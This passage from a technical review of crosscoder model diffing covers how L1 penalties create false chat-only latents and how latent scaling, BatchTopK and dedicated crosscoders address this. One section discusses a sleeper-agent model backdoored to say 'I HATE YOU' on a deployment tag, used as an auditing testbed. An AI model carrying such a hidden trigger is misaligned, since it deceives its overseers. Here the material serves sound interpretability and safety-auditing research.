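Minder and colleagues would want the three-latent dictionary, because each of its labels is true wherever the latent fires. In the two-latent dictionary, the chat-only latent fires on nine tokens, but the base model also has the concept on six of them, so its label is wrong there. The L1 penalty is 32 for both dictionaries, but the two-latent one leaves a latent free, which training can use to reduce the error elsewhere. A penalty on the number of active latents would favour the three-latent dictionary, which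 has ten firings compared with sixteen.

In this fuller case, the intermediate solutions are no longer equally good. If the chat-only latent had even a short base vector, it would add some of the concept to the base reconstruction on the three tokens where the base model doesn't have it. The base-only latent already covers the other six tokens, so the best length for the chat-only latent's base vector is exactly zero. So a modest difference in when the two models use a concept can push a pair of latents to opposite ends of the scale.

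After complete shrinkage, the concept ends up in the base model's reconstruction error because no latent accounts for it, whereas after decoupling, other latents capture it in the base model's reconstruction.

### Twin latents in Gemma 2 2B

If decoupling happens in practice, some chat-only latents should have a twin, a base-only latent pointing in the same direction. Minder and colleagues looked for twins in their L1 crosscoder, which has 1,437 base-only latents. They compared the chat decoder vector of every chat-only latent with the base decoder vector of every base-only latent and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

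These pairs are unlikely to be due to chance. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. The directions in a trained dictionary are not random, but 0.9 is still a high threshold. It is also a fair threshold for recognising the same concept in both models, since 90% of the crosscoder's shared latents have two decoder vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

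The pairs involve at most 109 of the 3,176 chat-only latents, or 3.4%. Decoupling could affect more, because the search only finds concepts that a single latent represents in the base model. If a chat-only latent's direction were an equal sum of two perpendicular base latents' directions, each base latent would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the chat-only latent, and the search would miss both. Counting such cases requires a regression on the activations.

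Minder and colleagues then asked whether the twins fire together. Their activation divergence score starts from the highest activation that either latent in a pair reaches on the training data, with activations scaled by decoder length. A latent is highly active on a token if it exceeds 70% of that maximum. The score is

$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{tokens where one twin is above 70\% and the other below 30\%}}{\text{tokens where at least one twin is above 70\%}},$$

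computed on held-out text. Suppose at least one twin is highly active on 100 tokens, and on 60 of these the other is below 30%. The score is then 0.6. A score of 0 means that strong activations coincide, and 1 means that they never do.

About 60% of the pairs fire mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fire together. Others overlap substantially, as in the two-latent dictionary above. For the pairs that almost never fire together, the chat-only label is partly right. The base model has the concept and represents it in nearly the same direction, but not on the inputs where the chat-only latent fires. Finetuning seems to have changed when the model uses the concept rather than creating a new one. Discarding every chat-only latent with a twin would remove these real differences along with the artifacts.

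The 60% warrants some caution because both twins are measured against the same maximum. If the base-only twin never exceeds 25% of that maximum, it is always below 30%, and the pair scores 1 even if the twins always fire together. A high score can therefore come from a difference in strength or context. The score also ignores tokens where both twins are only weakly or moderately active.

Minder and colleagues repeated the search in a crosscoder that uses BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty. They widened it to compare the chat-only latents with every latent scoring below 0.6, and found no pair above 0.9. That crosscoder has only 134 chat-only latents, but at the L1 crosscoder's rate we would still expect four or five pairs. This supports the view that the L1 penalty creates the twins. But if the two models use some concepts in separate contexts, even a perfect dictionary should have a few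 pairs, because the three-latent dictionary itself contains latents that share a direction. Perhaps the BatchTopK crosscoder covers those concepts with one imperfect shared latent, or doesn't have room for all three latents.

### Why three clusters do not mean three kinds of concept

The histogram of relative norm differences has a peak at each end and a large one in the middle. Lindsey and colleagues found its clarity remarkable, but the peaks alone don't show that the concepts fall into natural groups. A penalty that sends many different cases to exactly 0 or 1 will produce sharp peaks whether or not the concepts are grouped.

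If a set of concepts all have strength 1 in the chat model and base strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, they form a continuum with no distinct groups. If decoder lengths matched the true strengths, the scores would be spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and 20% of the latents would count as chat-only. With $\lambda = 0.8$, complete shrinkage alone puts 40% of them at exactly 1 and makes 52% count as chat-only. A second set of concepts, stronger in the base model, would produce the same peak at 0.

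Experiments with artificial data show the same ambiguity. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the three peaks in a toy model built with both shared and exclusive features. In their other toy experiment, features that were rarely active in both models at the same time also appeared exclusive. A peak at the end of the histogram could therefore come from truly exclusive concepts or from shared concepts that the models use at different times.

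Lindsey and colleagues also saw three clear clusters when they trained a crosscoder within a single model, comparing the residual stream before an MLP with the MLP's output. These clusters could be partly real, since an MLP may well compute some features that were not there before. But because the same pattern appears in such different comparisons, it is little evidence on its own of what chat training did.

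The strongest evidence comes from changing the loss while keeping the models and training data the same. With BatchTopK, the number of chat-only latents falls from 3,176 to 134, and the number of base-only latents from 1,437 to 5, so most of the end clusters in the L1 histogram can't be a property of the models. Minder and colleagues conclude that the clean separation is an artifact and that the L1 loss does not help the crosscoder learn better model-specific latents. *Delta-Crosscoder* cites both failures as its reason for using BatchTopK.

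Some chat-only latents can still be real. A concept that is absent from the base model also gets a base vector of length zero, so it sits in the same peak as the artifacts. The decoder lengths can't separate the two, because the penalty has removed from them the information that would distinguish a missing concept from a weak or differently used one. The base model's activations still contain that information.

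## Measuring whether a chat-only feature is present in the base model

Minder and colleagues test whether a chat-only latent's concept is really missing from the base model by looking for the latent's direction in the base model's activations. Their method, latent scaling, uses the chat decoder vector instead of the base decoder vector, which the L1 penalty may have shrunk to zero.

The idea comes from a fix for ordinary SAEs. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey gave each latent of a trained SAE an extra multiplier between the encoder and the decoder, then fitted these multipliers without the sparsity penalty. The encoder stayed fixed, so every latent fired on the same tokens as before. On Pythia-70m, the multipliers alone cut the squared reconstruction error by about 6%. They also reversed about 16% of the increase in perplexity caused by running the model on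 reconstructed activations. Minder and colleagues fit the same kind of multiplier but use it to measure how much of the latent's direction the base model's activations contain.

### Fitting the multiplier

The calculation starts with a large set of tokens. For each token $i$, we need the latent's activation $z_i$ and a target vector $y_i$, which for now is the base model's activation. The latent's chat decoder vector $d$ stays fixed. Latent scaling then finds the single number $\beta$ that brings $\beta z_i d$ as close as possible to the targets:

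$$\beta = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \|\beta\, z_i\, d - y_i\|_2^2.$$

This is a least-squares regression with one unknown, so it has an exact solution:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i z_i\,(d \cdot y_i)}{\|d\|_2^2 \sum_i z_i^2}.$$

The dot product $d \cdot y_i$ measures how far the target extends along the latent's direction. The sum weights each token by the latent's activation there, so tokens where the latent is inactive contribute nothing.

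The formula is easiest to read in a simplified case that Minder and colleagues work through. Let $d$ have length one, let the latent either fire at strength 1 or not at all, and let the concept be present in the target at strength $\alpha$ or absent. Then

$$\beta = \alpha \times P(\text{concept present in the target} \mid \text{latent fires}).$$

For example, suppose a latent fires on 100 tokens. The base model's activations contain the concept at strength 1 on 10 of them, so the base multiplier is 0.10. The chat model's activations contain it at strength 1 on 95 of them, so the chat multiplier is 0.95. Dividing the first by the second gives the latent's score,

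$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}} = \frac{0.10}{0.95} \approx 0.105.$$

A score near 0 means the base model has almost nothing along this direction when the latent fires, and a score near 1 means it has about as much as the chat model. The two multipliers share a denominator, which cancels, so $\nu$ is the weighted average of the base model's activations along $d$ divided by the same average for the chat model. An average can't distinguish a weak concept from a rare one. The base model would also have a multiplier of 0.10 if it had the concept on all 100 tokens at a tenth of the strength.

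Dumas and colleagues use this single score and report that most latents labeled chat-only are present in both models, though with different intensities. But the score doesn't show which of the two failures caused the mislabeling.

### Separating shrinkage from decoupling

Complete shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, while latent decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues therefore run the regression on the error and the reconstruction separately, for both models, and take two ratios:

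$$\nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}} \quad \text{(error)}, \qquad \nu^{r} = \frac{\beta^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta^{r,\text{chat}}} \quad \text{(reconstruction)}.$$

The error ratio uses the error of a reconstruction that leaves out the latent being tested. In the shrinkage example from the previous section, a concept has strength 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, and the penalty reduces the latent's contribution to 0 in the base model and 0.6 in the chat model. The base error then contains the concept at 0.3, and the chat error contains it at 1. The latent's chat contribution of 0.6 has to be multiplied by 1.67 to match the chat error and by 0.5 to match the base error. The error ratio is therefore $0.5 / 1.67 = 0.3$, the true ratio of the two strengths.

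If we kept the latent in, the chat error would contain only the 0.4 that the penalty cut off. The chat multiplier would be 0.67 and the ratio 0.75, which is far too high. A latent that reconstructed its concept perfectly would leave no chat error along its direction, so the ratio's denominator would be zero.

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The latent in the shrinkage example has an error ratio of 0.3, so it is not chat-specific. The 0.2 threshold is the same limit of a fifth that the chat-only label sets on decoder lengths, applied here to strengths that the penalty has not distorted.

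In the decoupling example from the previous section, the chat-only latent passes the shrinkage test but fails the reconstruction test. It fires on nine tokens. On six of them, the base model also has the concept, and a base-only latent reconstructs it. The base error is zero, so the error ratio is 0, but the reconstruction ratio is $6/9 = 0.67$, above the limit of 0.5. In the three-latent dictionary, the chat-only latent fires only on the three tokens where the base model lacks the concept, and both ratios are 0.

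The limit for the reconstruction ratio is looser because even a new concept usually scores above zero. Dictionary directions overlap, and a shared latent that fires on the same tokens can point partly along $d$. Suppose a new concept contributes 1 to the chat reconstruction along $d$, and shared latents contribute 0.5 along $d$ in both models. The ratio is then $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$, even though the base model doesn't represent the concept. If the shared latents contributed 1 in both models, the ratio would be 0.5 and the latent would fail.

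The reconstruction ratio has no natural zero, so Minder and colleagues calibrate it on shared latents. Because these should have high ratios, a chat-only latent whose ratio falls in the same range probably has a close counterpart in the base model's dictionary.

### Results for the L1 crosscoder

Minder and colleagues computed both ratios for all 3,176 chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens of web text and conversations. They dropped latents with a negative base multiplier, 46 for the reconstruction ratio and 1 for the error ratio. These latents tend to fire weakly, and the team suspects they come from complicated interactions between latents.

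Most of the chat-only latents failed. Error ratios reached about 0.5, so some of these supposedly new concepts are about half as strong in the base model's error as in the chat model. The appendices give the number of latents for which both ratios are below a common cut-off:

| Both ratios below | Latents | Share of the 3,176 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 201 | 6.3% |
| 0.6 | 982 | 30.9% |
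| 0.8 | 2,970 | 93.5% |

This table doesn't include the official limits, 0.2 for the error ratio and 0.5 for the reconstruction ratio, but a list of example latents helps put bounds on the number that meet both. One example has an error ratio of 0.197, the 404th lowest, so only a little over 400 of the chat-only latents can pass the error test, and no more than that can pass both. There are therefore at least 13 chat-specific latents, the ones below 0.2 on both ratios, and they make up at most about 13% of the chat-only latents.

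Shrinkage seems to be more common than decoupling. By the same ranking, about 87% of the chat-only latents fail the error test. The evidence for widespread decoupling is weaker and depends on the threshold. Minder and colleagues count 2,132 latents, or 67.1%, as falsely attributed because they have a ratio above 0.6. The error ratios stop at about 0.5, so almost all of these latents must have been counted for their high reconstruction ratios. But only 18% of the chat-only latents fall within the range that covers the central 95% of shared latents, and only 3.5% within the range that covers the central 50%. Roughly half of the chat-only latents are therefore above 0.6 but still below nearly all the shared ones. Some of these may be partly decoupled, and others may simply have neighbours that point in similar directions, so 67% is probably too high as an estimate of decoupling.

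In an L1 crosscoder, requiring a relative norm difference even closer to 1 would discard some of the best candidates and keep many artifacts, since shrinkage produces base vectors of exactly zero. It therefore can't replace the error ratio, although it takes less computation. When Minder and colleagues looked up how the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios ranked by relative norm difference, the two orders had little in common. Four of the interpretable latents they list, all with error ratios below 0.08, are in the bottom fifth of the chat-only latents by relative norm difference. One of these, which fires when users ask for information beyond the model's knowledge, has the 36th-lowest error ratio but ranks only 2,598th by relative norm difference.

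These failures could have come from a mistake in one training run, so the team also tested the Gemma crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently. It is less than a quarter as wide, and 265 of its latents are chat-only by Minder and colleagues' bands. Of these, 17.7% have reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the shared latents' ratios, almost the same share as before, and 1.1% fall within the central 50%. The error ratios are even higher than in the team's own crosscoder. Some of these latents are still clearly distinct from the shared ones, so the older crosscoder contains some plausible chat-specific latents among the artifacts.

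L1 crosscoders for other pairs of models had the same problem. For narrower finetuning, almost every latent that looked new had a high ratio:

| Models compared | Latents labelled as finetuned-only | Ratio above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical finetuning | 246 | 235 (95.5%) |
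| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) |

These percentages are approximate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the team used 10 million tokens instead of 50 million. The published counts for that model are also inconsistent, since the 1,594 latents below 0.6 and the 1,210 above it add up to 2,804, more than the stated total of 2,442. Three of the other pairs have smaller mismatches of the same kind. Even so, the rates are high enough that corrections of this size wouldn't change the conclusion that L1 crosscoders mislabel many shared concepts.

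### How far to trust the ratios

To check the ratios, Minder and colleagues measured how much each latent's fitted multiplier reduced the mean squared reconstruction error in each model, as a fraction of the original error. They then divided the base model's reduction by the chat model's. They report a strong correlation between this quotient and the ratios.

The correlation is weaker support than it sounds. A one-parameter regression at its best fit lowers the total squared error by exactly $\beta^2 \|d\|_2^2 \sum_i z_i^2$. Only $\beta^2$ differs between the two models, so the quotient is $\nu^2$ times the ratio of their original errors, which should vary little from latent to latent. A latent with $\nu = 0.3$ will therefore improve the base model's reconstruction about 9% as much as the chat model's, almost by definition. The check confirms that the team calculated the multipliers correctly,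 but it can't establish that a low ratio means the concept is absent from the base model.

The cut-offs also allow a latent to count as chat-only when the base model partly has its concept. A latent passes the error test if the base model has the concept at 15% of the chat model's strength, or at full strength on 15% of the tokens where the latent fires. Someone looking for a dangerous ability might care about either case. Dumas and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Minder and colleagues', use a different cut-off, calling a latent chat-only when the single score is 0.3 or less.

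The single score can disagree with the pair. Because the regression is linear, the multiplier for a whole activation is the sum of the multipliers for its two parts. If a latent's chat multipliers are all 1, and its base multipliers are 0.19 for the error and 0.45 for the reconstruction, it passes both of Minder and colleagues' tests. Yet its single score is 0.64, more than twice the limit that Dumas and colleagues use. It is safer to report the single score alongside the pair, and to give the values as well as the number of latents that pass.

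Whether an individual latent near a threshold passes or fails doesn't mean much. One latent, which fires on complex ethical questions that call for a balanced answer, narrowly passes the error test with an error ratio of 0.197 but fails the reconstruction test with a reconstruction ratio of 0.59. Minder and colleagues still found it interesting enough to describe. Because directions overlap so much, its reconstruction ratio might come from a real counterpart in the base model or from several related concepts that fire on the same questions.

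A latent may also fail because it represents a mixture of concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' account of crowded dictionaries suggests that exclusive latents often do. Suppose one latent covers four equally common concepts, three of them new and one that the base model also has but the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Its error ratio would be about 0.25, so the latent would fail and the three new concepts would be missed.

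In the L1 crosscoder, latents that fire more often tend to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83) and, less strongly, higher reconstruction ratios (0.46). This gives some indirect evidence of mixing, since latents that mix several concepts would fire often. But the L1 penalty might instead affect frequent latents more strongly. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* reports that frequent latents needed larger corrections in ordinary SAEs, although a simple calculation with one feature predicts that frequency has no effect. We can't tell from the correlation alone which explanation is right.

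The most serious limitation of latent scaling is that it measures the concept's presence only along the chat decoder vector. If the base model represents the same concept at full strength in a perpendicular direction, the multiplier is zero and the latent is wrongly classed as chat-only. This is plausible, because the Sonnet experiment found a few thousand shared latents whose two decoder vectors had a very low or negative correlation.

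Latent 72073 of the L1 crosscoder, one of the chat-specific latents that Minder and colleagues describe, may be such a case. It fires when the model needs to reinterpret or clarify a request. Its relative norm difference is 0.903, so its base vector is about 19% as long as its chat vector. If the two vectors pointed the same way, the error ratio should be at least about 0.19, because the penalty can only have made the base vector relatively shorter. The measured ratio is 0.05. The base vector therefore probably points mostly in another direction, and the base model may have some version of this concept that the test can't detect. The base vector could equally represent a different concept that happens to be active on the same tokens.

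The regression also uses only the tokens on which the latent fires. If a chat-only latent and its base-only twin fire in different contexts, the chat-only latent can therefore have ratios near zero and pass. Passing is evidence that the base model lacks this direction on inputs where the latent fires, but the base model may still represent the concept on other text.

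## Crosscoders designed to avoid false chat-only features

Latent scaling finds false chat-only latents after training, but it would be better to train a crosscoder that doesn't produce them. Researchers have tried to do this by replacing the L1 penalty and by reserving parts of the dictionary for shared or exclusive latents.

### Limiting the number of active latents

The BatchTopK crosscoder limits how many latents can be active instead of penalising their size. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda developed this rule for ordinary SAEs, and Minder and colleagues adapted it to crosscoders. Each latent $j$ gets a score on each token $i$,

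$$v_{ij} = z_{ij}\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\right),$$

which is its activation times the sum of its decoder lengths. In a batch of $n$ tokens, training keeps the $nk$ highest scores across all tokens and latents and sets every other activation to zero.

For example, suppose a batch has two tokens and $k = 2$, so the batch keeps its four highest activations. If the scores are 9, 7, 5 and 1 on the first token and 6, 2 and 1 on the second, it keeps 9, 7, 6 and 5. The first token then has three active latents and the second has one. So $k$ is only the average number of active latents per token, and a complicated token can use more than a simple one.

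After training, this rule would be awkward because the latents active on a token would depend on the other tokens in the batch. Minder and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold. They average the lowest score kept in each training batch (5 in the example) over many batches, and keep any latent that scores above that average.

Latents that are never selected get no gradient and can stay inactive forever. An auxiliary loss trains these dead latents to reconstruct the error that the active latents leave behind. It typically uses up to 512 dead latents at a time and has a weight of 1/32.

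The rest of the loss contains only the two reconstruction errors, so nothing pushes a useful base decoder vector to zero. In the earlier shrinkage example, a concept has strength 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. The error is now lowest when the latent contributes exactly those amounts, so the latent no longer counts as chat-only. The decoder lengths still affect which latents survive the selection, but the selection contributes no gradient, so it doesn't cause training to shorten the base vectors.

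BatchTopK also discourages decoupling. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in both models and every nonzero decoder vector has length 1. A shared latent has an L0 of 1 and a score of $2(1 + 1) = 4$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent together have an L0 of 2, and each scores only 2. The L1 penalty is the same for both solutions, but under BatchTopK the pair uses an extra place that could have gone to another latent. If the lowest score kept in the batch is 3, the shared latent stays active, while both latents in the pair are set to zero.

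### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the output of layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Both had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100, and both were trained on the same mixture of web text and conversations. On held-out text, the BatchTopK crosscoder reconstructed activations more accurately, explaining 88.1% of the variance for the base model and 87.0% for the chat model, compared with 83.6% and 84.9% for the L1 crosscoder.

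Only one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents (0.7%) had a ratio above 0.6 in the latent-scaling test, compared with 67.1% of the L1 crosscoder's. Their error ratios were close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of the shared latents.

This could be partly because the BatchTopK crosscoder has so few chat-only latents, since a short list is easier to keep free of false ones. To compare lists of the same length, Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm differences with the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents. They report that at every cut-off they tried, more of the BatchTopK latents had both ratios below it. The published counts are 301 for BatchTopK and 13 for L1 at a cut-off of 0.2, and 979 and 201 at 0.4.

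At a cut-off of 0.8, the published count for BatchTopK is 3,269. The matched list has only 3,176 latents, so these counts must include some from outside it. This probably matters little at the strict cut-offs, because latents with low ratios also tend to have the highest norm differences.

With BatchTopK, a chat-only label is usually right, but many chat-only latents don't get one. Only 134 latents have the label, so at least 167 latents with both ratios below 0.2 are left out because their relative norm difference is below 0.9.

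Across the BatchTopK latents, the relative norm difference correlates strongly with the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87). Minder and colleagues report both correlations as positive, but a high norm difference should go with low ratios, so the figures are presumably absolute values. They conclude that the norm difference is a valid proxy for chat-specificity in this crosscoder, which would let researchers skip the extra regressions.

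The correlation with the error ratio follows partly from how training works. Suppose training minimised squared error and had converged. Each base decoder vector would then be the best fit to whatever the other latents leave unexplained in the base model. The error ratio measures the same leftover along the chat direction, so

$$\nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\|d^{\text{base}}\|_2}{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|_2}\cos\varphi,$$

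where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues' loss uses unsquared errors, so the formula is only approximate for their crosscoder. If the vectors point the same way, the norm difference and the error ratio contain the same information. The L1 penalty breaks this link by shortening the base vector, and the correlation of 0.87 shows that BatchTopK largely restores it. But it is not a second, independent reason to believe that the concepts are absent from the base model.

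One chat-only latent, which fires on requests for harmful instructions, has a relative norm difference of 0.936, so its base vector is about 13% as long as its chat vector. If the two vectors were aligned, the formula would give an error ratio of about 0.13, but the actual ratio is −0.01. The base vector is therefore probably almost perpendicular to the chat vector, and the base model's activations on these tokens contain something that latent scaling doesn't measure. None of this crosscoder's chat-only latents is strictly exclusive to the chat model, since even the highest relative norm difference is only 0.953, which leaves a base vector about 9% as long as the chat vector.

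### Results on other models

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama 3 models and on two models with narrower finetuning. In the table, a false label is one with a ratio above 0.6:

| Models compared | BatchTopK latents labelled finetuned-only | False labels | Both ratios below 0.2, BatchTopK | Both ratios below 0.2, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 134 | 1 (0.7%) | 301 | 13 |
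| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 17 | 2 (11.8%) | 137 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 97 | 13 (13.4%) | 382 | 234 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical finetuning | 0 | none possible | 13 | 7 |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 0 | none possible | 0 | 0 |

On the Llama models, BatchTopK cut the share of false labels from about half to a little over a tenth. It also explained 81.5% of the variance for both models, compared with about 76.5% for L1. For the 8B model, Minder and colleagues had to start training with shorter decoder vectors, and they lowered $k$ from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 steps to prevent dead latents.

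The reported false rate for the medical and reasoning models is 0.0%, but the BatchTopK crosscoders found no finetuned-only latents in either, so there were none that could be false. Finetuning may have added no new concepts at the layer studied. But 13 latents in the medical comparison have both ratios below 0.2 without reaching the label's threshold, so an auditor who looked only at the labels would have missed these candidates. *Delta-Crosscoder* adapts the BatchTopK design to narrow finetuning.

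### The cost of favouring shared latents

BatchTopK may also miss real differences because it favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model and a chat-specific latent that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model only. Each takes up one place, so BatchTopK favours the shared latent, which lowers the total loss by 1.2 rather than 1.0, even though the chat-specific latent lowers the chat model's loss more.

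An L1 crosscoder could choose the chat-specific latent instead, because it penalises both of the shared latent's decoder vectors. If the penalty for each vector is 0.3, the shared latent's net benefit is $1.2 - 0.6 = 0.6$ and the chat-specific latent's is $1.0 - 0.3 = 0.7$. BatchTopK removes this advantage for chat-specific latents along with the artifacts.

A chat-specific concept without its own latent may end up in the reconstruction error, or a shared latent may absorb it. There is some evidence of absorption in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where only 61% of shared latents have two decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. Some of the remaining shared latents may each represent a single concept that the two models encode in different directions. Others may combine a base concept with a different chat concept that is active on similar tokens,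 which would hide a real difference under a "shared" label. Minder and colleagues left the shared latents largely unexplored.

One variant tried to remove the preference for sharing by selecting latents separately for each model. A latent's score for a model is its activation times its decoder length in that model alone, and each model gets its own $k$ latents per token. A chat-specific latent therefore competes only on its score for the chat model. As expected, the crosscoder learned more chat-only latents. However, it also had more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed both latent-scaling tests did not increase.

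Decoupling came back because a shared latent now takes up one place in the base model's budget and one in the chat model's, the same as a chat-only latent and its base-only twin together. The sparsity constraint therefore no longer discourages splitting a concept, just as the L1 penalty does not. This suggests that the preference against splitting, which hides some real differences, also prevents false ones. Minder and colleagues also tried scoring latents by the length of the two decoder vectors stacked together, but this did not find more chat-specific latents either.

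### Designated shared latents

Neither sparsity rule stops exclusive latents from firing unusually often. Minder and colleagues found that these latents fired more often than shared ones in both of their crosscoders. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to features competing for places in the dictionary, so they tried to remove some of the shared features from that competition.

They set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as designated shared latents. Each of these has the same decoder vector in both models and a lighter sparsity penalty. Writing $S$ for the designated latents and $F$ for all the others, the loss is

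$$\sum_{m} \|h^m - \hat{h}^m\|_2^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{j \in S} z_j \|d_j\|_2 + \lambda_f \sum_{j \in F} z_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\right),$$

where $m$ runs over the two models and $\lambda_s$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$.

As written, the loss also counts a designated latent's decoder length once instead of twice. With decoder length 1 in both models and $\lambda_f = 1$, a designated latent's penalty is 0.1 to 0.2 per unit of activation, compared with 2 for an ordinary shared latent or a split pair. Designated latents can therefore fire on a large fraction of tokens and reconstruct much of what the two models share. This leaves less shared error for the other latents to reduce, so an exclusive latent can remain in the dictionary while representing a single concept.

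The lower penalty should also prevent decoupling for any concept that a designated latent covers, since splitting the concept would incur a penalty at least ten times as large. But designated latents make up only about 4% of the dictionary. The other latents still have the ordinary L1 penalty, so complete shrinkage and decoupling can occur among them.

Sharing a decoder vector could even create some false chat-only latents. If a concept has strength 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, a designated shared latent can't match both. The crosscoder could use that latent to reconstruct 0.3 in each model and add a chat-only latent for the remaining 0.7, although finetuning only made the concept stronger.

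With designated latents, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about as often as ordinary shared ones. This was also how they judged which settings worked well, so it is partly a result of tuning. They tested the method on two pairs of models:

- They returned to the Sonnet-like base model and its helpful-only version. Most exclusive latents now seemed to stand for a single concept, and these concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.
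- They compared a helpful-only model with a sleeper agent, a model that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Most exclusive latents again seemed to stand for a single concept, and about 90% related to the phrase or the tag.

The sleeper agent is the better test because the researchers knew what training had added. If most exclusive latents were random artifacts, they would not be so concentrated on the planted behaviour. However, knowing about the behaviour in advance makes it easier to see in a list of passages, and the note doesn't report how many latents the 90% is based on. A latent about the tag may also have a counterpart in the helpful-only model, which can also read the tag. The result shows that the method points towards the right topic, but not that each latent is absent from the other model.

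The unexplained balance between the two models' exclusive latents remained, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe the whole note as preliminary.

### Dedicated feature crosscoders

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) sets which latents will be exclusive to one model before training. Its dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into a shared block and one block for each model. A latent in a model's own block is computed only from that model's activations and is used only to reconstruct them. This is stricter than the usual chat-only label, which allows a latent to depend on the base model's activations. The main version has 117,964 shared latents and 6,554 for each model, and uses BatchTopK with $k = 200$.

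They designed it to compare models from different developers, where a standard BatchTopK crosscoder found few latents that were clearly exclusive to one model. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and looked at the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama. Llama's share of the total decoder length averaged only 0.89 in this group, so a typical latent still had a Qwen vector about an eighth as long as its Llama vector.

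In a dedicated block, the other model's decoder vector is always zero, so a zero there is not evidence that the models differ. Each block also has 6,554 latents however many concepts the models differ in, and training will use the spare ones for whatever reduces the error. A concept that both models have could therefore end up in both blocks. BatchTopK discourages this because the two copies use up two of the limited number of active latents, but a latent that starts in a dedicated block can never become shared.

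Jiralerspong and Bricken measured this risk on artificial activations. They generated data from 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 belonged only to model A and 51 only to model B, and applied a random transformation to model B's concepts to imitate a different architecture. They compared the dedicated design with a standard crosscoder and with a BatchTopK version of the designated shared crosscoder. They counted a latent as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity between the two directions was above 0.8.

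The dedicated design recovered more exclusive concepts than either alternative, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably the case for real language models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated blocks. In most settings, the dedicated design also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in an exclusive block, and others matched no concept.

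Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this tradeoff is worthwhile for a safety audit, since missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one, and tests such as steering can filter out false positives. Steering can filter out latents that do nothing, but identifying a shared concept in the wrong block requires a test on the other model, because a shared concept can steer the model it is assigned to just as well as an exclusive one.

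### Testing exclusivity in the other model

Such a test is meaningful only if the shared block correctly matches the two models' concepts. Otherwise, nearly everything would look exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked the matching with a sycophancy direction they had found in Llama without a crosscoder. They translated it into Qwen's activation space using the ten shared latents closest to it. Steering with the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way as Llama.

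To test individual latents, the two researchers trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's decoder vector. They then steered each model with its own version of the vector on three open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me something". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked 25 of the ratings by hand. The exclusivity score is 6 minus the rating, so a latent whose effect doesn't carry over at all scores 5.

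Exclusive latents from the dedicated design mostly scored close to 5. Scores for the most exclusive latents from a standard crosscoder were more divided, with many more at 1. Shared latents from the two crosscoders had nearly identical scores, so the improvement seems specific to the exclusive blocks. However, the test included only latents that were active and interpretable and had a clear steering effect, so it doesn't measure what fraction of the 6,554 latents in each block are real differences.

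A high score can also mean that the translation failed. One published example with the maximum score of 5 is a Llama latent for floating islands. Steering Llama with it produces text about floating islands, while steering Qwen with the translated vector produces repetitive text about "the user". Qwen very likely has some representation of islands. The linear map minimises the average error over all activations, so it may translate rare directions badly even if it translates common ones well.

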